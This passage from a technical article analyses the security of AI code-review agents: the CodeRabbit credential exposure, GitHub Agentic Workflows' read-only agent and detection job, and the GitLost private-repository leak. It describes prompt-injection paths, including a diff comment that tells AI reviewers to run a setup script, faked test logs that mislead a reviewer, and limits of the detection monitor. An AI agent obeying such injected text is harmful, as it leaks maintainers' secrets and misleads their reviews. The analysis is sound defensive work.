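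Amiet's title refers to write access on 1 million repositories, a number taken from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes projects on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key would not have opened. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering one or more repositories. The researchers tried the key on only a few of them, to avoid disrupting the service. Even 80,000 installations is a far larger exposure than a flaw in one project's workflow, because one company held access to all its customers' code. The attacker needed only a free trial and a repository of their own.

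CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company turned RuboCop off within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no other service outside the sandbox and added automatic checks to prevent another deployment outside it. A subheading says that no customer data was accessed, but the text reports only no evidence of access, which is usually the most such an investigation can establish.

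Amiet considers it hopeless to stop every checker from running a contributor's code, because CodeRabbit supports dozens of checkers and each may gain new features. Amiet recommends assuming that the code will run, and running the tool in an isolated environment with no credentials and as little network access as possible.

Isolation protects credentials, but a maintainer should still look at any change to the files that control the tests. Copilot does not review dependency files such as `package.json`, where a JavaScript project also defines its test command. A contributor can change that command so that it succeeds without testing anything, and an AI reviewer that relies on the output may approve a broken change.

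## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a read-only agent and a separate job that writes

An AI reviewer has to publish its findings, so some part of the workflow needs a token that can write to the project. GitHub Agentic Workflows doesn't give the agent that token. The agent can only request a comment or a code change, and a separate job carries out the request after the agent has finished.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents, including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, inside GitHub Actions. GitHub promotes it for tasks such as sorting issues and investigating failed builds, but a repository owner can also use it for code reviews. The owner describes the task in a Markdown file, with settings at the top for the trigger, the permissions and the kinds of output the agent may request. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary workflow.

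GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows on 13 February (@IT, *GitHub、IssueやPull Requestの処理を自動化する「GitHub Agentic Workflows」テクニカルプレビュー公開*, 2026), a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026) and the full version on 28 October (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). Some details may still change, because GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets the rules for the agent's requests, was still a working draft on 1 October.

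### From the agent's request to the posted comment

Before the agent starts, the workflow checks the role of whoever triggered it and cleans the text of issues, descriptions and comments. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the cleaning disables HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites, replaces look-alike characters and cuts off very long text. This stops some disguised instructions but not those written in plain English.

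The agent's job has read-only permissions by default. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner, and a firewall limits its web traffic to approved sites. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the model provider and passes the agent's requests along. This should prevent the kind of theft that Microsoft demonstrated in Claude Code Action. But GitHub warns owners not to rely on the proxy to check who is calling it, so a hostile program in the container could presumably use the model at the owner's expense without obtaining the key.

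Some agents don't work in a closed container, so GitHub offers a looser mode that gives them access to programs installed on the runner. It also lets them read and write the account's home directory. On a machine reused across jobs, that directory may contain cloud credentials, and a file an agent alters there may remain for the next job.

To post a review, the agent records a structured request with the type of action and the text to publish. It saves any proposed code change as a patch. In an example from GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent requests a new issue, and a job with permission to write issues creates it. The owner declares the permitted types of action in advance and can limit how many requests the agent makes. If the owner has declared only comments, the agent cannot get code committed by requesting it.

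Fixed filters enforce these limits and remove text that looks like a credential. A detection job then gives the requests, the patch and the workflow's original prompt to another AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. This agent has no write access and returns only a pass or a fail. If it returns a pass, the writing job runs with the permissions for that type of output, such as `issues: write` for a comment.

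### The date library's pull request

In the invented pull request, a comment in the diff contains an instruction for AI reviewers to run a setup script. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a default that blocks pull requests from forks unless the owner allows them, so the review would not start under that default.

If the owner allows forks, an ordinary `pull_request` run still cannot post the review, because GitHub's read-only default for forks also applies to the writing job. The owner would have to use `pull_request_target` or have a maintainer start the workflow by hand. GitHub can also withhold content from the agent based on how much the owner trusts the content's author and whether anyone has merged it. A strict setting would hide the change the agent is supposed to review, so the owner has to relax that setting too.

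The instruction then reaches the agent intact, because diffs aren't on GitHub's list of the text it cleans. If the agent has a shell and the fork's files are in the container, the script can run. The table assumes the owner has kept the default isolation, added no credentials and declared comments as the only output.

| Attempted harm | What the design does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model key or a write token | Blocks it by keeping both out of the container | Possible misuse of the model through the proxy |
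| Committing code to the library | Blocks it, because the agent's job is read-only | Nothing, unless the owner also declares code changes as an output |
| Sending files to a stranger's server | Blocks it unless the firewall allows that site | The posted comment can carry text out |
| Altering files to mislead the review | Confines the changes to the agent's job | A misleading comment |
| Getting a bad change approved | Reduces the approval to a comment | A maintainer may believe it |

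A reviewer built on this design still reads strangers' diffs and posts in public, so GitHub overstates the protection when it claims on its website that the design cuts all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The protection against data theft depends mainly on keeping private data out of the agent's reach, which is also how the design would satisfy the Rule of Two.

The detection job is poorly suited to catching a manipulated verdict because it checks for leaks and malicious changes, and a "no problems found" comment contains neither. The detection agent also receives only the saved requests, patch and prompt, not the live repository, so it has little basis for judging whether the review is correct.

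### GitLost: a permitted comment with private data

Microsoft recommends GitHub's design as a pattern for AI workflows, but Microsoft owns GitHub. Outside evidence is limited. GitInject did not test the product, and GitHub's architecture document gives no figures for the share of attacks the detection job catches or the share of harmless outputs it blocks.

In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on the design. In *GitLost*, Levi explains that a stranger could post an issue in an organisation's public repository that would lead the agent to retrieve data from the organisation's private ones. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the workflow then published what the agent had read. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls the attacker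 "unauthenticated", which presumably means someone with no rights in the organisation, because posting an issue requires a GitHub account.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents this as a flaw in the product, whereas Expert Insights attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. The second description seems more accurate, because a workflow's standard token doesn't give access to an organisation's other private repositories, so the owner must have given this agent wider access. Still, the attack needed only permission to read and an output that the owner had allowed. If the detection job was running, it missed the leak.

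An owner can prevent this by denying workflows that handle strangers' text access to private repositories. Rojas reports that the full release added "enclaves" to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories, but mentions no independent test of them.

### Running the tests in a job with nothing to steal

Separate jobs can also give a reviewer without a shell some of what it would learn by running the code. A test job runs the stranger's code with no secrets and no write access, and saves the output as a log. A review job then gives the log and the diff to an agent without a shell, and a posting job publishes the comment. For pull requests from forks, GitHub already withholds secrets and write access from an ordinary `pull_request` run, so the owner can run the tests there and start the review from another workflow when the tests finish.

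If the date library's setup script runs in the test job, it can waste computing time or corrupt the log, but there is no key for it to steal. The reviewer still gets the build result, the list of failing tests, and any reports from code checkers, which may be enough for many reviews.

The reviewer can no longer debug interactively. In the earlier time-zone helper example, it could flag a possible bug from reading the code, but couldn't write and run a test to confirm it.

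The owner could narrow this gap by letting the reviewer submit a new test as structured output. The test job would run it and return another log. An injected instruction could replace the test with another program, but that program would be no more dangerous than the stranger's own code, which the test job already runs. The drawback is delay, because Agentic Workflows carries out requests only at the end of a workflow. SSW, a software consultancy, notes that a step that depends on the result therefore needs a separate workflow. One extra round might be acceptable, but an investigation like Opus 5's review of the yt-dlp change would probably take too many, and would also need network access.

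The test log is as untrustworthy as the diff, because the stranger's code runs during the tests and can print anything, including instructions to the reviewer or a false statement that every test passed. The owner can make a false pass harder to produce by taking the test command and existing tests from the default branch. But the new code often runs in the same process as the tests and can interfere with them.

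The review job should therefore treat the log as plain text and limit its length, since a huge log costs more for the model to process. It should not run any file from the test job or load one as project instructions. A failed test is fairly good evidence of a problem, because a stranger who wants a change accepted gains little by faking a failure. A passed test deserves less weight, particularly if the pull request also changes the tests.

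### What the separation costs

The owner has to install GitHub's command-line extension, write the Markdown file, compile it, and commit both the Markdown and the compiled file. In strict mode, the compiler rejects wildcard website addresses and write permissions for the agent. These restrictions are sensible, but an owner converting an existing workflow may have to redesign parts of it.

Each review also takes longer. GitHub counts one extra job for carrying out the agent's requests, and detection adds another. Detection also adds a model cost. According to @IT, a run with Copilot's default settings during the technical preview usually used two premium requests, one for the agent and one for detection. If the owner also requires a person to approve the writing job, the comment isn't posted until that person approves it.

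By default, GitHub stops a run when its estimated model cost reaches $10, and skips the agent once a workflow has used $50 within 24 hours. These limits cap the bill, but they also let a stranger switch the reviewer off by submitting enough pull requests. In GitInject's test with Claude Opus 4.7, a hostile pull request cost $1.11, so about 45 of them would reach the $50 limit.

An owner who needs an output that isn't on the fixed list can add a custom job or give the agent write permission directly, but GitHub describes both as separate trust boundaries. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) also warns that the product's protections don't cover them. A workflow built with the product can therefore lack the separation that makes it safer. Anyone checking a workflow needs to look at its actual permissions and at every job that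 uses the agent's output.

Finally, the owner has to trust the detection job. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the job runs automatically when a workflow has declared outputs. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the reviewer, with a different prompt, so text that misleads the reviewer may mislead the detector too. An owner can add scanners that don't use a model, such as TruffleHog for credentials and Semgrep for suspicious code. These won't share the model's mistakes, though TruffleHog missed many of the passwords in Apiiro's research. GitHub's preview setting, `staged: true`, displays the proposed outputs without publishing them. An owner who ran the reviewer this way for a few weeks would see how often the detector blocks a harmless comment.

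### Refusing outsiders' pull requests instead

An owner could avoid most of this work by running the reviewer only on changes from project members. This author filter also stops strangers from manipulating the reviewer's verdict, which job separation does not, and saves the cost of running the model on their changes. However, a maintainer then has to review every outside contribution without the AI.

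A small library that receives a few outside pull requests a month is probably better off refusing automatic reviews. A maintainer will read those changes anyway, and can start an AI review of one that looks harmless. A project that receives dozens a day would benefit more from separate jobs, as long as a misleading comment can't get a change merged without a person reading the change.

Separating the jobs helps even owners who exclude outsiders, because a member's pull request can contain a stranger's text. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, its read-only job still prevents it from committing code.
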